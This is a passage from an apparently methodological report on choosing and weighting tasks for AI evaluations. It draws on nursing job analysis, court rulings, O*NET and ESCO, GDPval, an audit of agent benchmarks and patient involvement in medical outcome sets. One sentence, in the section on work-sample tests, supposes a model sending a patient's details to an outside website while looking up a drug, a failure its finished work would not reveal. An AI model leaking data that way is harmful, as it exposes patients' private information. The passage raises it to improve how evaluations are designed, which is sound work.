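In the court cases Knapp and Knapp review, judges expected people who do the job to take part in the analysis and the sample to reflect differences between regions and workplaces. They also held that a good job analysis is not enough to defend a test if its developers fail to show how the questions relate to the tasks.

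In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, Black and Hispanic teachers in New York sued in 1996 over a certification test that members of both groups passed at much lower rates. Margolis and colleagues report that the developer had reviewed teacher-training materials, consulted education experts, and surveyed teachers and the faculty who train them. The court still found the test invalid, partly because the developer had not analyzed teachers' tasks first, documented whom it interviewed, or linked the questions to what competent teaching requires. By comparison, nearly half the AI benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with no evidence of validity.

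Legal acceptance is only weak evidence that a method finds the right tasks. The state later replaced the New York test with one of reading and writing, and the court accepted the new test against its own expert's advice. Margolis and colleagues suggest that the judge may simply have found it obvious that every teacher needs to read and write. Knapp and Knapp cite the view that courts have held licensing exams to looser standards than the testing profession's own, so a court can uphold a poor exam.

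### Weighing common tasks against grave ones

Developers who have ratings of both frequency and importance need a rule for combining them. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 5. A common but minor task rated 5 for frequency and 2 for importance scores 10 if the developers multiply the ratings and 7 if they add them. A rare but important task rated 1 for frequency and 5 for importance scores 5 if they multiply and 6 if they add. The rare task therefore gets half the common task's weight under multiplication and 86% of it under addition.

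In 1989, the measurement researcher Michael Kane and three colleagues proposed weighting each task by multiplying its frequency rating by its importance rating. One advantage is that a task nobody does gets no weight, provided the frequency scale starts at zero, whereas adding the ratings would still give it weight for being important. The product also resembles an expected loss, which is the number of times a task comes up multiplied by the harm from getting it wrong.

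The resemblance breaks down when the ratings are not proportional to the real quantities. Suppose the common task comes up 100 times a week and a mistake costs $10, while the grave task comes up once a week and a mistake costs $10,000. If mistakes are equally likely in both, the grave task accounts for ten times the expected loss. Yet the two tasks could easily receive the ratings above on 5-point scales, and multiplying those ratings would give the grave task half the weight of the common one. Actual counts and costs are better inputs than ratings when evaluators can estimate them.

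Four activities from the nursing survey show how much the rule matters with real data:

| Activity | Frequency (0–5) | Importance (1–5) | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and giving medications | 4.77 | 4.91 | 23.4 | 9.7 |
| Using approved terminology in records | 4.67 | 4.35 | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Performing emergency care | 2.29 | 4.55 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Providing postpartum care and education | 0.59 | 3.68 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

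The nurses considered emergency care more important than correct terminology. Yet emergency care would receive only 51% as much weight as terminology if developers multiplied importance by frequency, and 76% as much if they added the two. Both methods give the more common task more weight because the importance ratings vary much less than the frequency ratings. Across all 149 activities, average importance ranges from 3.35 to 4.91, while average frequency ranges from 0.59 to 4.88. Developers who want importance and frequency to have equal influence have to rescale the ratings first.

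Postpartum care has an average frequency of 0.59 across all nurses, including the 71% whose workplaces never provide it. Among the others, the average is 2.05. The lower figure suits a test of nurses in general, and the higher one suits a test of nurses whose workplaces provide this care. AI evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether a score should describe a whole occupation or only the workplaces likely to use the system.

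Asking how much time people spend on each part of a job does not solve the weighting problem either. NCSBN asked nurses how many hours of their last shift they spent on each of the eight categories in the test plan. Because nurses do several things at once, the answers added up to about 42 hours for a shift of about 12 and a half. After NCSBN scaled them to total 100%, every category had between 11.2% and 15.1%, close to the 12.5% of an even split.

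O'Neill and colleagues tested how different rules for combining frequency and criticality change a whole blueprint. For the family doctors' exam, they took the frequency of each diagnosis from a 2012 national survey of doctor visits and asked a panel how critical it is to diagnose and treat each condition correctly. They combined the two in seven ways, from frequency alone to criticality alone, with weighted sums in between. As criticality gained influence, the cardiovascular share of the blueprint fell from 17.6% to 8.5%, and the share for the female reproductive system rose from 3.2% to 6.5%. The exam's actual blueprint correlated at 0.90 with the frequency-only version and at 0.50 with the criticality-only version.

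When only criticality counts, heart disease gets a smaller share of the test, while muscles and joints get the largest (15.6%). This is probably because O'Neill and colleagues added up the ratings of all the diagnosis codes in each category, so a category with many codes gets a large share even if most of them are minor. Like coverage percentages, these shares depend on how finely the work is divided.

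O'Neill and colleagues conclude that choosing the weights is a policy decision about what the test is meant to measure, and that data can only show whether the decision is reasonable. The same applies to AI evaluations, so evaluators should publish their weighting rule and show how the ranking of models changes under at least one other rule.

Another option is to leave the tasks where failure is most serious out of an AI evaluation's average and report failures on them separately, so that good results on other tasks don't hide them. In a driving test, for example, a candidate who runs a red light can fail despite doing everything else perfectly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) examines the use of critical errors in professional exams.

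Separate reporting works only if the test has enough grave items. A model that passes ten out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 passes out of 100, the upper limit is 3%. Candidates' limited time restricts the number of questions in exams for people, so the number of questions in a category usually also sets its weight. Evaluators of AI models can set the weight independently of the number of items, so they can run hundreds of items on a task that counts for 2% of the score.

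### How accurate the ratings are

All these rules depend on workers reporting their work accurately, and some of NCSBN's figures are hard to believe. Nurses whose workplaces provide postmortem care reported doing it an average of 1.97 times on their last day of work. Nurses in the survey had about nine patients each that day, so this would mean about two deaths per nurse. Perhaps many of them answered for a typical week or for the whole ward. The expert panel's estimate was no more plausible, averaging 1.60 across all nurses compared with 1.33 in the survey, so agreement between workers and experts evidently doesn't guarantee that a figure is right.

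NCSBN also reports a reliability of 0.92 out of 1 for the ratings, but this statistic measures whether nurses who rate some activities highly also rate others highly. It would be high even if nurses differed only in how generously they rate, so it cannot show that the ratings are accurate.

A more direct test is to plant tasks in the survey that nobody in the job does. When Green and Stutzman (1986) tried this, more than half of the workers reported spending time on at least one of them. These errors most distort the results for rare tasks. If 2% of nurses do a task and 5% of the others tick it by mistake, about 7% will report doing it, and most of those reports will be false.

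The evidence on consistency is better. Dierdorff and Wilson (2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies of job analysis. After correcting for the number of raters and the length of the scales, they found that ratings of specific tasks were more consistent than ratings of general activities. Frequency and importance were the most reliable scales, which supports the usual practice of asking about them. Job holders were less consistent than professional analysts or technical experts. But job holders know the work best, so surveys need many of them to average out their differences, although averaging does not remove errors they share.

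Morgeson and Campion (1997) list 16 possible sources of such errors. Some are social, such as pressure to conform in a panel or wanting to make one's job look important. Others are cognitive, such as carelessness and information overload, which are both likely when someone has to rate a hundred similar statements. NCSBN reduced the load by asking each nurse about only 25 or so activities. Evaluators can do the same, and can add a few planted tasks to check how carefully people answered. They should also compare the reported frequencies with work records where these exist.

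### What changes when the candidate is an AI model

Job analysts list what is worth testing in people, so they can leave out much that the rest of a person's preparation covers. Margolis and colleagues note that a licence typically requires education and experience as well as an exam. New nurses have a nursing degree or diploma, and 97.9% of those in NCSBN's survey had received a formal orientation, most often about ten weeks alongside an experienced colleague. A model that passes the same exam has met only one of these requirements. The licensing exam also covers only what matters for protecting the public, so even a complete list of its content would omit work that an employer cares about.

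Analysts may also omit steps that every worker does without thinking. Someone summarising a patient's chart will usually notice if page three is about a different person, and will ask for a missing page instead of guessing what it said. Task statements don't need to mention such steps if people rarely get them wrong, but a model might get them wrong. Panels do include some basic steps, but they choose them with human mistakes in mind. NCSBN's list has "Properly identify client when providing care", presumably because the consequences are serious when a nurse fails to do it.

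For the same reason, some of the weights may be too high for a model. Nurses rated medication calculations 4.66 for importance, and it makes sense to test people on them. But a model with a calculator may rarely get the arithmetic wrong, so the same questions would reveal little about it, although it could still struggle to choose the right numbers to enter.

A test does not have to list the steps. In a work-sample test, the candidate receives the materials a worker would have and produces the finished work. If a model fails to notice that a page in the chart belongs to another patient, its summary will include that patient's illness and lose marks, even if no one wrote down "check that every page belongs to the patient". The evaluator then needs the job analysis only to decide which pieces of work to ask for and how much each should count, and it is well suited to both.

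This reply works only if the test materials are as untidy as real ones. If the evaluators clean up the charts first, no stray page remains for the model to miss. The graders also have to notice the error, which is difficult if they use a marking list written with human mistakes in mind. Some failures, such as sending a patient's details to an outside website while looking up a drug, leave no trace in the finished work. Evaluators can reduce these gaps by recording what the model does as well as what it produces. They can also apply Flanagan's technique to the models, by collecting cases from trial runs in which a model did especially well or badly and building the causes of the failures into the test materials.

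## Occupational task databases as a source of evaluation tasks

Few teams can afford a job-task analysis for every occupation an evaluation should cover. O*NET (the Occupational Information Network) provides free task lists and ratings for more than 900 occupations. AI researchers have used it to pick occupations for a benchmark, find gaps in existing benchmarks, survey workers about automation (WORKBank) and classify conversations with AI systems.

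### How O*NET lists and rates tasks

The current version, O*NET 31.0, came out in August 2026. It has 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, such as "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." Analysts link the statements to 2,087 detailed work activities so that occupations can be compared. They group these activities into 332 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information".

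O*NET's first task statements came from an older government list, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), a chapter in a review of O*NET, describes an early trial with 80 occupations. For each occupation, the developers took 7 to 30 critical tasks from the dictionary, asked workers to rate them, and invited the workers to add any that were missing.

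Analysts still write the statements. Their sources include feedback from workers, research into new technologies and information from professional associations, according to O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* that the O*NET team decides whether a worker's suggestion describes a new task, with software handling some of the review. If it does, the team includes the new statement in later surveys to collect ratings. Release 31.0 lists 338 new or revised statements at this stage.

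Workers supply most of the ratings. The U.S. Department of Labor draws a random sample of businesses and asks people there who do the job to complete a standard questionnaire. For some occupations, experts answer instead. Respondents mark whether each task is relevant to their job and, if it is, rate its frequency from 1 to 7 and its importance from 1 to 5. The database reports relevance as a score out of 100, in effect the percentage of respondents who marked the task as relevant. A safety procedure that everyone must know but hardly anyone uses could therefore score 100 for relevance, 5 for importance and 1 for frequency.

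### Old ratings and general wording

O*NET publishes a release every quarter, but the task ratings change much more slowly. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings in release 31.0 for 205 of the 912 occupations with survey data. Release 29.0 had new ratings for only 80, according to *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. If each main release represents a year's work, updating all 912 occupations would take about four and a half years at the pace of release 31.0 and more than eleven at the pace of release 29.0. A task that became common in 2024, such as correcting text drafted by a language model, may go unrated in many occupations for years.

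The delay is partly financial. The National Research Council explains that, on a fixed budget, the programme can survey occupations more often only if it questions fewer people in each or merges some occupations.

Another problem is that O*NET describes tasks in general terms. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that its statements omit the procedures, tools, documents and responsibilities of particular workplaces, all of which an evaluator has to supply to turn a statement into a test. Citing the sociologist Michael Handel's 2016 assessment of O*NET, the paper adds that occupational categories group together people with different tasks. O*NET lists 54,269 job titles under 1,016 occupations, an average of more than 50 per occupation.

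This generality is partly deliberate. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) says the aim is to help users tell occupations apart, not necessarily to capture every subtle difference between jobs in different industries. The survey usually targets a subset of each occupation that includes most of its workers, so a nurse on an oil rig may never receive a questionnaire. An evaluator testing a model for that setting would need to ask such nurses directly.

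The ratings also have weaknesses. The National Research Council notes that O*NET's importance scales do not define points such as "very important", so raters apply their own standards. It also describes a field trial in which the team sent employers 15,529 of the original questionnaires to pass on to workers. Only 2,489 (16%) came back, mainly because most employers never distributed them. The Department of Labor then had the questionnaires simplified, but the council considered the changes inadequate. It was more positive about workers' ratings of tasks, citing Dierdorff and Wilson's study among others.

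### How GDPval chose its tasks

GDPval is the OpenAI benchmark whose method of choosing fields Kan and colleagues called a mistake. It uses O*NET mainly to select occupations, while working professionals write the tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe these steps:

1. They kept the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024.
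2. They assigned each occupation to the sector where most of its workers are.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task as digital or non-digital. An occupation passed if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total by weight.
4. From each sector, they took the five digital occupations with the highest total wages. Retail trade has only four, which makes 44 in all.
5. They recruited professionals with at least 4 years of experience in these occupations, and 14 on average. Each wrote tasks based on their own work, consisting of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product.
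6. The writers matched their tasks to O*NET statements to check the range, and reviewers examined each task at least three times. The result was 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so the 44 occupations are not simply the best-paid ones. They include registered nurses, who together earn $323 billion a year, and concierges, who earn $1.8 billion. Concierges are included because only four digital occupations in real estate earn more in total. Patwardhan and colleagues do not explain why retail has only four occupations. Probably no fifth one passed the digital test, since the smallest of the four, private detectives, has total wages of only $2.4 billion.

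Each step narrows the range of work that a GDPval score can describe:

| Step | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Large sectors | Nine sectors with 76% of GDP | Smaller sectors, such as construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants |
| Digital occupations | Occupations with at least 60% digital tasks | Mostly manual jobs |
| Highest total wages | 44 occupations | Digital occupations with fewer workers or lower pay |
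| Self-contained computer work | Tasks that end in a digital product | Manual tasks, conversations, and work that needs proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge |
| Writing and review | 1,320 tasks | Tasks of a few minutes, and those a colleague could not do from the files provided |
| Publication | 220 tasks | 25 of the 30 tasks in each occupation |

Because GDPval is limited to self-contained computer work, it leaves out parts of even the occupations it covers. For a nurse, it can include a written report but not an injection or a conversation with a patient. The prompts also contain the full context, which workers often have to find out for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their length on average, omitting details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

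A single task can also sound broader than it is. Hua and colleagues examined one in which the model creates a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. They conclude that a good result supports a claim about producing this kind of document, not about administering grants, because the test does not check how the document works in an actual grant review.

### The 60% threshold and its weights

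Whether an occupation counts as digital depends on how much weight each of its tasks receives. Patwardhan and colleagues divided the three O*NET ratings by their maximum values and averaged the results:

task weight = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

An occupation's digital share is the total weight of its digital tasks divided by the total weight of all its tasks. Averaging ratings has the same effect as adding them, so rare tasks keep much of their weight, as they do in a licensing exam that adds frequency and importance ratings.

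Suppose an occupation has one hands-on task with the top rating on all three scales, which gives it a weight of 1. It also has four desk tasks, each rated 1 for frequency, 3 for importance and 40 for relevance, which gives each a weight of 0.38. The desk tasks make up 60.4% of the total weight, so the occupation counts as digital. Yet everyone in the occupation does the hands-on task constantly, while fewer than half do any particular desk task, and those who do it do so rarely. Multiplying the three ratings instead would put the digital share at 12%.

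This may help explain why registered nurses passed. In NCSBN's survey, new nurses rated preparing and giving medications highest in importance and among the highest in frequency, and little of that work is done at a desk. GPT-4o's labels may also have contributed, since a statement about planning or recording care can sound digital even when much of the work happens at the bedside.

The two O*NET releases that Patwardhan and colleagues used had no ratings to average for 36 occupations. These included software developers, project management specialists and financial analysts, three occupations that are in GDPval. For these three, the researchers in effect counted every task equally. The gap is probably smaller now, since O*NET has survey data for 912 of its 923 detailed occupations.

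Patwardhan and colleagues checked each occupation's share of digital tasks against a measure economists use to describe the content of jobs. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks involved more analytical and less manual work. But that measure also comes from O*NET, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in the database.

### Weights and scores in GDPval

Wages determine which occupations enter GDPval but not how much each one counts. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each gets 2.3% of the weight in a plain average. If the weights followed total wages, general and operations managers would get about 16% and concierges 0.06%. The five real estate occupations earn about 2% of the wages of all 44 but supply 11% of the tasks. The five in professional services earn 25% and also supply 11%. The choice of weights affects the overall score because the models' results varied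 considerably between sectors.

Professionals scored each model by comparing its work with a human expert's, both unlabeled. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 results. The graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. Two graders who compared the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

The scoring counts every loss equally, whether the entry was harmful or was usable but slightly worse than the human version. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used them in real life.

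These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. OpenAI's results had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 by the time of the paper. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are much newer and almost certainly do better.

### An audit of 43 agent benchmarks

O*NET can also help find gaps in existing benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over several steps in an environment such as a web browser. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches until new tasks added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks.

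GPT-5 then matched each task's instructions to all the relevant entries in two hierarchies from O*NET. The first sorts work into 23 job families, such as management or law, and then into occupations and tasks. The second sorts it by activity, down to the 41 general work activities.

Human annotators checked a sample of the matches, but the paper gives two different accounts of this check. According to the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, with agreement of about 90%. According to an appendix, three annotators checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% to 93%. Either result would be good enough for broad comparisons, but annotators who see a model's answer before judging it may be inclined to accept it. Errors matter more for fields with few tasks, where a few wrong matches can change the share substantially.

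The main finding is too large for such errors to explain. The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, a job family that Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Other fields receive little attention even though much of their work is digital:

| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
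| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to specify and a computer can often check the result, whereas a manager's decision may have no agreed answer and may take months to prove right or wrong. Bean and colleagues similarly found that many benchmarks use whatever data is readily available.

The percentages don't measure all AI testing, because the audit includes only agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues say that many neglected fields already have tests of single steps, such as classifying a document. The percentages are also based on the number of examples, so a large benchmark can affect them much more than a small one. ColBench, which Wang and colleagues class as software engineering, contributed 860 of the sampled tasks, while the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, contributed nine. Some concentration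 on software is also reasonable, because programs can do work in many other fields.

The audit's results for activities are less convincing. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues estimate account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. They got these figures by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's importance rating for each activity. An even split among the 41 activities would give each one 2.4%, so the figure for computers is about what this method would give an activity of average importance. It isn't evidence that people spend little time working with computers. The benchmarks also have almost no tasks that involve dealing with other people, which is better evidence of a gap because almost every job requires it.

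### How the unit of counting changes coverage

GDPval had the highest coverage in the audit, at 47.8% by job family and 58.5% by activity. These percentages are 11 ÷ 23 and 24 ÷ 41, and nearly all the other coverage figures also equal a whole number divided by 23 or 41. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have counted job families and general activities, and one matching task may have been enough for a whole family to count. This is an inference, because their formula refers only to the share of "unique paths" through each hierarchy.

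The audit's result for GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, supports this reading. GAIA covers 47.8% of job families, the same share as GDPval, even though Wang and colleagues describe its tasks as less explicitly grounded in real work. If a single match counts as covering a family, a few questions on law or health would be enough to produce such a result.

Three benchmarks have activity figures that are multiples of one ninth instead: 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. This may be because a higher level of the activity hierarchy has nine groups. If so, these figures are not comparable with the rest. For example, TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips, appears to cover slightly more activities (44.4%) than WebArena, a test of work on many kinds of website (43.9%).

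A test's coverage is much lower when measured in smaller units. The following figures for GDPval's 220 public tasks combine counts by OpenAI and by Wang and colleagues with the current size of O*NET, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

| Unit | Covered by GDPval | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General work activities | 26 | 41 | 63% |
| Job families | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Task statements for the chosen occupations | 208 | 1,470 | 14% |
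| Occupations with detailed data | 44 | 923 | 5% |
| All task statements in O*NET | 208 | 18,838 | 1% |

The first row uses OpenAI's count of 26 activities, two more than Wang and colleagues found, so some of the variation comes from how tasks were matched to activities. The unit used to measure coverage has a far greater effect, since the same GDPval tasks could be described as covering nearly two thirds of work or about a hundredth of it.

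The lowest figure understates GDPval's coverage because the total includes manual tasks that the benchmark was never meant to cover. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 tasks that involve using a computer, and GDPval would cover about 4% of those. Many task statements are also similar, so a model that can do one task may well be able to do others like it. The highest figure is too high to support a claim about occupations, since "Getting Information" includes both looking up a phone number and taking a patient's history.

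For a claim about a particular occupation, the most useful denominator is that occupation's list of task statements, preferably weighted. OpenAI's count of 208 out of 1,470 comes closest to this, but it combines all the occupations. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so coverage could be much lower for some than for others. Publishing the count for each occupation would show where the gaps are.

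### Reducing O*NET to 18 activities

Hua and colleagues consider occupations too broad to describe what a benchmark tests, and component skills such as retrieval too narrow. A "healthcare" score could come from only a few kinds of task, while a retrieval score does not show that a model can carry out an investigation. They therefore used O*NET to list activities that recur across occupations, such as advising, inspection and record-keeping.

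They began with release 30.2 and kept occupations that involve knowledge work and require a fair amount of education or experience. With help from GPT-5.5, they removed task statements about manual work, performing and routine clerical work, which left 12,464 statements. They then applied a stricter screen to select 8,372 of these for building the list. They rewrote the selected statements without profession-specific vocabulary and used a clustering program to sort them into 108 groups by similarity of meaning.

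Over four rounds, a language model summarised the groups and proposed broader activity headings, which a panel of experts reviewed. The panel rejected the first three versions, which had 38, 39 and 16 headings, and accepted the fourth, which had 18. Hua and colleagues then assigned all 12,464 statements to those 18 headings.

So the number 18 and any coverage percentage based on the list depend on the panel's judgment as well as the data. Hua and colleagues don't identify the panel's members or give its reasons for rejecting each version, so other researchers would find it hard to tell whether a different panel would have chosen the same list.

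The starting set also depends on the O*NET release. Hua and colleagues selected occupations by education and experience using O*NET's Job Zones, which group occupations by the preparation they need. O*NET introduced a new system of zones in February 2026 and updated the assignments of 325 occupations, so the same rule could select different occupations in an earlier release.

The 18 activities also differ greatly in size. Analysis has 1,732 statements, or 13.9% of the total, and rule enforcement has 30, or 0.2%. If every activity gets equal weight, each gets 5.6%. Weighting by number of statements gives analysis 58 times as much weight as rule enforcement, but these counts don't measure how much people do either activity. A database has more statements about an activity if more occupations include it or if the writers divided it more finely. Hua and colleagues warn that their counts are not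 labour-market weights.

### What changes with a European database

Hua and colleagues tested how far the list depended on O*NET by applying it to ESCO, the European Commission's database of skills, competences, qualifications and occupations. They selected 5,826 skills that ESCO marks as essential for at least one occupation in the upper groups of the international classification of jobs. A language model assigned each skill to one of the 18 activities or to "none of the above".

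The model placed 98.3% of the skills in one of the activities. This shows that the activities are broad enough to cover skills from another database. It is weaker evidence that they divide up work well, because a few very broad activities would do even better on the same test. The model also reported high confidence in only two thirds of its choices.

The activities' shares changed considerably:

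| Activity | Share of O*NET statements | Share of ESCO skills |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Fabrication | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| Coordination | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| Design | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Rule enforcement | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Analysis | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Administration | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Troubleshooting | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Hua and colleagues attribute the differences to what each database lists. O*NET describes tasks within occupations, so troubleshooting appears many times, once for each kind of equipment or system. ESCO describes abilities that people can take from one job to another, such as advising. The differences therefore do not mean that Europeans give more advice than Americans. The selection of occupations also differed, which may account for some of the variation.

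If a test copies a database's proportions, the choice of database affects how much weight each kind of task gets. A 100-task test that followed O\*NET would have about three tasks on advising and seven on troubleshooting, while one that followed ESCO would have about nine on advising and two on troubleshooting.

Switching from O*NET to ESCO moves about 22% of the total weight from eleven of the 18 activities to the other seven. A model that performs equally well on all 18 gets the same score either way. If a model averages 20 points more on the seven activities that gain weight than on the eleven that lose it, with similar scores within each group, its overall score is about 4.4 points higher under ESCO.

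## Whose judgment decides what is covered

Many AI evaluations leave the choice of tasks to people in the occupation. MedHELM surveyed 29 clinicians, for example, and GDPval had experienced professionals write its tasks. The usual argument for doing this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who do a job know its tasks best.
2. An evaluation should cover the work as people actually do it.
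3. Therefore, the people who do the job should define what the evaluation covers.

The argument depends on practitioners broadly agreeing, and it leaves out the judgment of others with a stake in the work, such as patients and employers. It also combines listing the tasks and weighting them into one decision. A doctor may know every task in a clinic but have no special authority to decide how much a patient's discomfort should count against the clinic's costs.

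Medicine has decades of experience with a similar problem. If one trial of a treatment measures pain and another measures survival, nobody can combine their results. Researchers in many fields have therefore drawn up core outcome sets, which are short lists of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure. They often use a Delphi study to choose the outcomes. *The COMET Handbook* says the most notable work has come from OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), which held its first conference in 1992. Two of its leading members had noticed that European and North American trials of rheumatoid arthritis used different measures. Choosing outcomes for a trial raises the same question as choosing tasks for an evaluation: who decides what a good result is.

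### How fatigue became a measure of rheumatoid arthritis

The first conference's core set for rheumatoid arthritis included tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical function and a blood test for inflammation. It did not include fatigue, although *Assessing fatigue in women over 50 years with rheumatoid arthritis* cites estimates that 40% to 70% of people with the disease experience it.

Patients began taking part in the OMERACT conferences in 2002. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, call fatigue the most important example of what patients added to the research agenda. *Incorporating the patient perspective into outcome assessment in rheumatoid arthritis* reports that a large majority at the seventh conference agreed that fatigue might deserve a place in the core set.

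Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues (2007), in *Patient Perspective*, describe a workshop at the eighth OMERACT conference where 80 people, 20 of them patients, considered whether fatigue matters to patients, whether researchers can measure it, and whether measuring it adds anything. A review had found 23 fatigue scales in 71 studies, and six of the scales had adequate evidence behind them.

To find out whether fatigue adds anything, the organisers estimated how much of the change in each measure the other measures could not account for, as a share of the total for all measures. Fatigue's share was 22%, 27% and 13% in three datasets, where equal shares would have been 13% or 14%. Fatigue therefore seemed to carry at least as much separate information as a typical measure in the core set. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because random error also counts as change that other measures cannot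 account for, so an unreliable scale would appear informative too. The lowest share also came from by far the largest dataset, which had 1,043 patients, while the others had 53 and 24.

The full conference then voted, and 89% agreed that studies of rheumatoid arthritis should measure fatigue whenever possible.

The doctors who drew up the original core set knew how to treat the disease, but patients live with it between appointments. People who do a job can know its tasks well and still miss some of its most important results. The same could happen when evaluating an AI system that writes discharge letters. A panel of doctors would probably check that the diagnosis and drugs are correct, while a patient might ask whether the letter clearly says when to stop taking the drugs.

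It also helped that patients only had to put fatigue on the agenda, and that everyone then examined the evidence for it. Kirwan and de Wit add that patients need training and support to take part fully, and that the relationship between patients and doctors can cause difficulties. Both helped organise patient involvement at OMERACT and drew partly on their own experience, so their account may be favourable.

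### How far patients and clinicians disagree

Surveys suggest that fatigue was not an isolated oversight. In *The importance of stakeholder selection in core outcome set development*, Avery, Chalmers and colleagues (2015) had 115 patients, 17 nurses and 52 doctors rate the same 68 items for a core outcome set. The table shows the share of items each group rated essential. Patient-reported outcomes are those that only the patient can describe, such as tiredness.

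| Group | All items | Patient-reported outcomes | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 78% | 61% | 100% |
| Nurses | 69% | 80% | 46% |
| Doctors | 38% | 21% | 58% |

A survey of doctors alone would have produced a list half as long as the patients' list. Patients may give high ratings more freely, but that can explain only part of the gap, because nurses rated more of the patient-reported outcomes as essential than patients did. Nurses were also poor stand-ins for patients on adverse events, because they considered fewer than half of them essential.

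*Core outcomes in neonatology* (Webbe, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) compared the pattern of ratings, which does not depend on how generously each group rates. In the first round of a three-round Delphi study on research into newborn babies in hospital, the average ratings of parents and former patients correlated at 0.83 with those of nurses and therapists, but at only 0.51 with those of doctors. Doctors' and researchers' ratings correlated at 0.96. Adding researchers to a panel of doctors would therefore make the panel look broader without changing its list much.

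By the last round, the ten outcomes parents and former patients rated highest included pain, suffering, parents' bonding with the baby and parents' involvement in care. Nurses and therapists also had pain, suffering and bonding in their top ten. Doctors and researchers had none of the four in theirs, and none of the four is among the 12 outcomes in the final set.

The consensus rule helps explain this. An outcome qualified only if, in every group, more than 70% rated it as critical and fewer than 15% rated it as unimportant. This kept doctors from outvoting parents, but it also gave every group a veto, so an outcome that mattered enormously to one group could be left out because too few members of another rated it as critical.

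Sixteen people then met and voted on the outcomes that had qualified and those that had narrowly missed. They were five parents or former patients, three nurses or therapists, five doctors and three researchers. An outcome needed 70% of the votes, or 12 of the 16, to be included. The parents, former patients, nurses and therapists had eight votes, so they needed at least four doctors or researchers to agree.

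Only 22% of the parents and former patients who started the survey completed all three rounds, compared with 71% of everyone else. Because the rule counted each group separately, this dropout did not reduce their formal influence, but the 53 who remained may not have been typical. Webbe and colleagues checked whether people who left early had rated outcomes differently and found two outcomes for which the difference could have changed the result, both of which were discussed at the meeting.

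*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warned that core sets may serve researchers in universities and industry more than patients. The neonatal study shows this can happen even when parents are the largest group at the start.

### Specialists who rate their own procedures

Practitioners of different specialties also disagree. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) reexamined how a nine-member RAND/UCLA panel had rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) on the usual 1-to-9 scale. They separated the ratings of the panel's three vascular surgeons, who perform this operation, from those of the six other doctors.

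Across 782 hypothetical cases, the surgeons' ratings averaged 5.1 and the other doctors' 4.5. When the panel rated whether surgery was necessary in 221 cases, the surgeons' ratings averaged 6.8 and the other doctors' 5.8.

In a bigger European panel, doctors also rated their own specialty's treatment more favorably than doctors from the other specialty did. Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, asked 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five countries to rate two treatments for narrowed heart arteries. Surgeons perform bypass operations, and cardiologists perform angioplasty, which widens the artery with a small balloon. Depending on the patient's condition, surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. For long-standing stable angina, the two specialties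 differed by 1.8 points in how they rated one treatment relative to the other. Nationality mattered less. Spanish doctors rated angioplasty higher for most conditions, but the other countries showed no clear pattern.

These differences may come from self-interest or from experience, since surgeons see more of the patients helped by surgery. We cannot tell from the ratings which specialty was right. Either way, people who do a kind of work tend to rate it more highly than their colleagues do. Evaluators should expect this when they ask a panel which tasks are essential.

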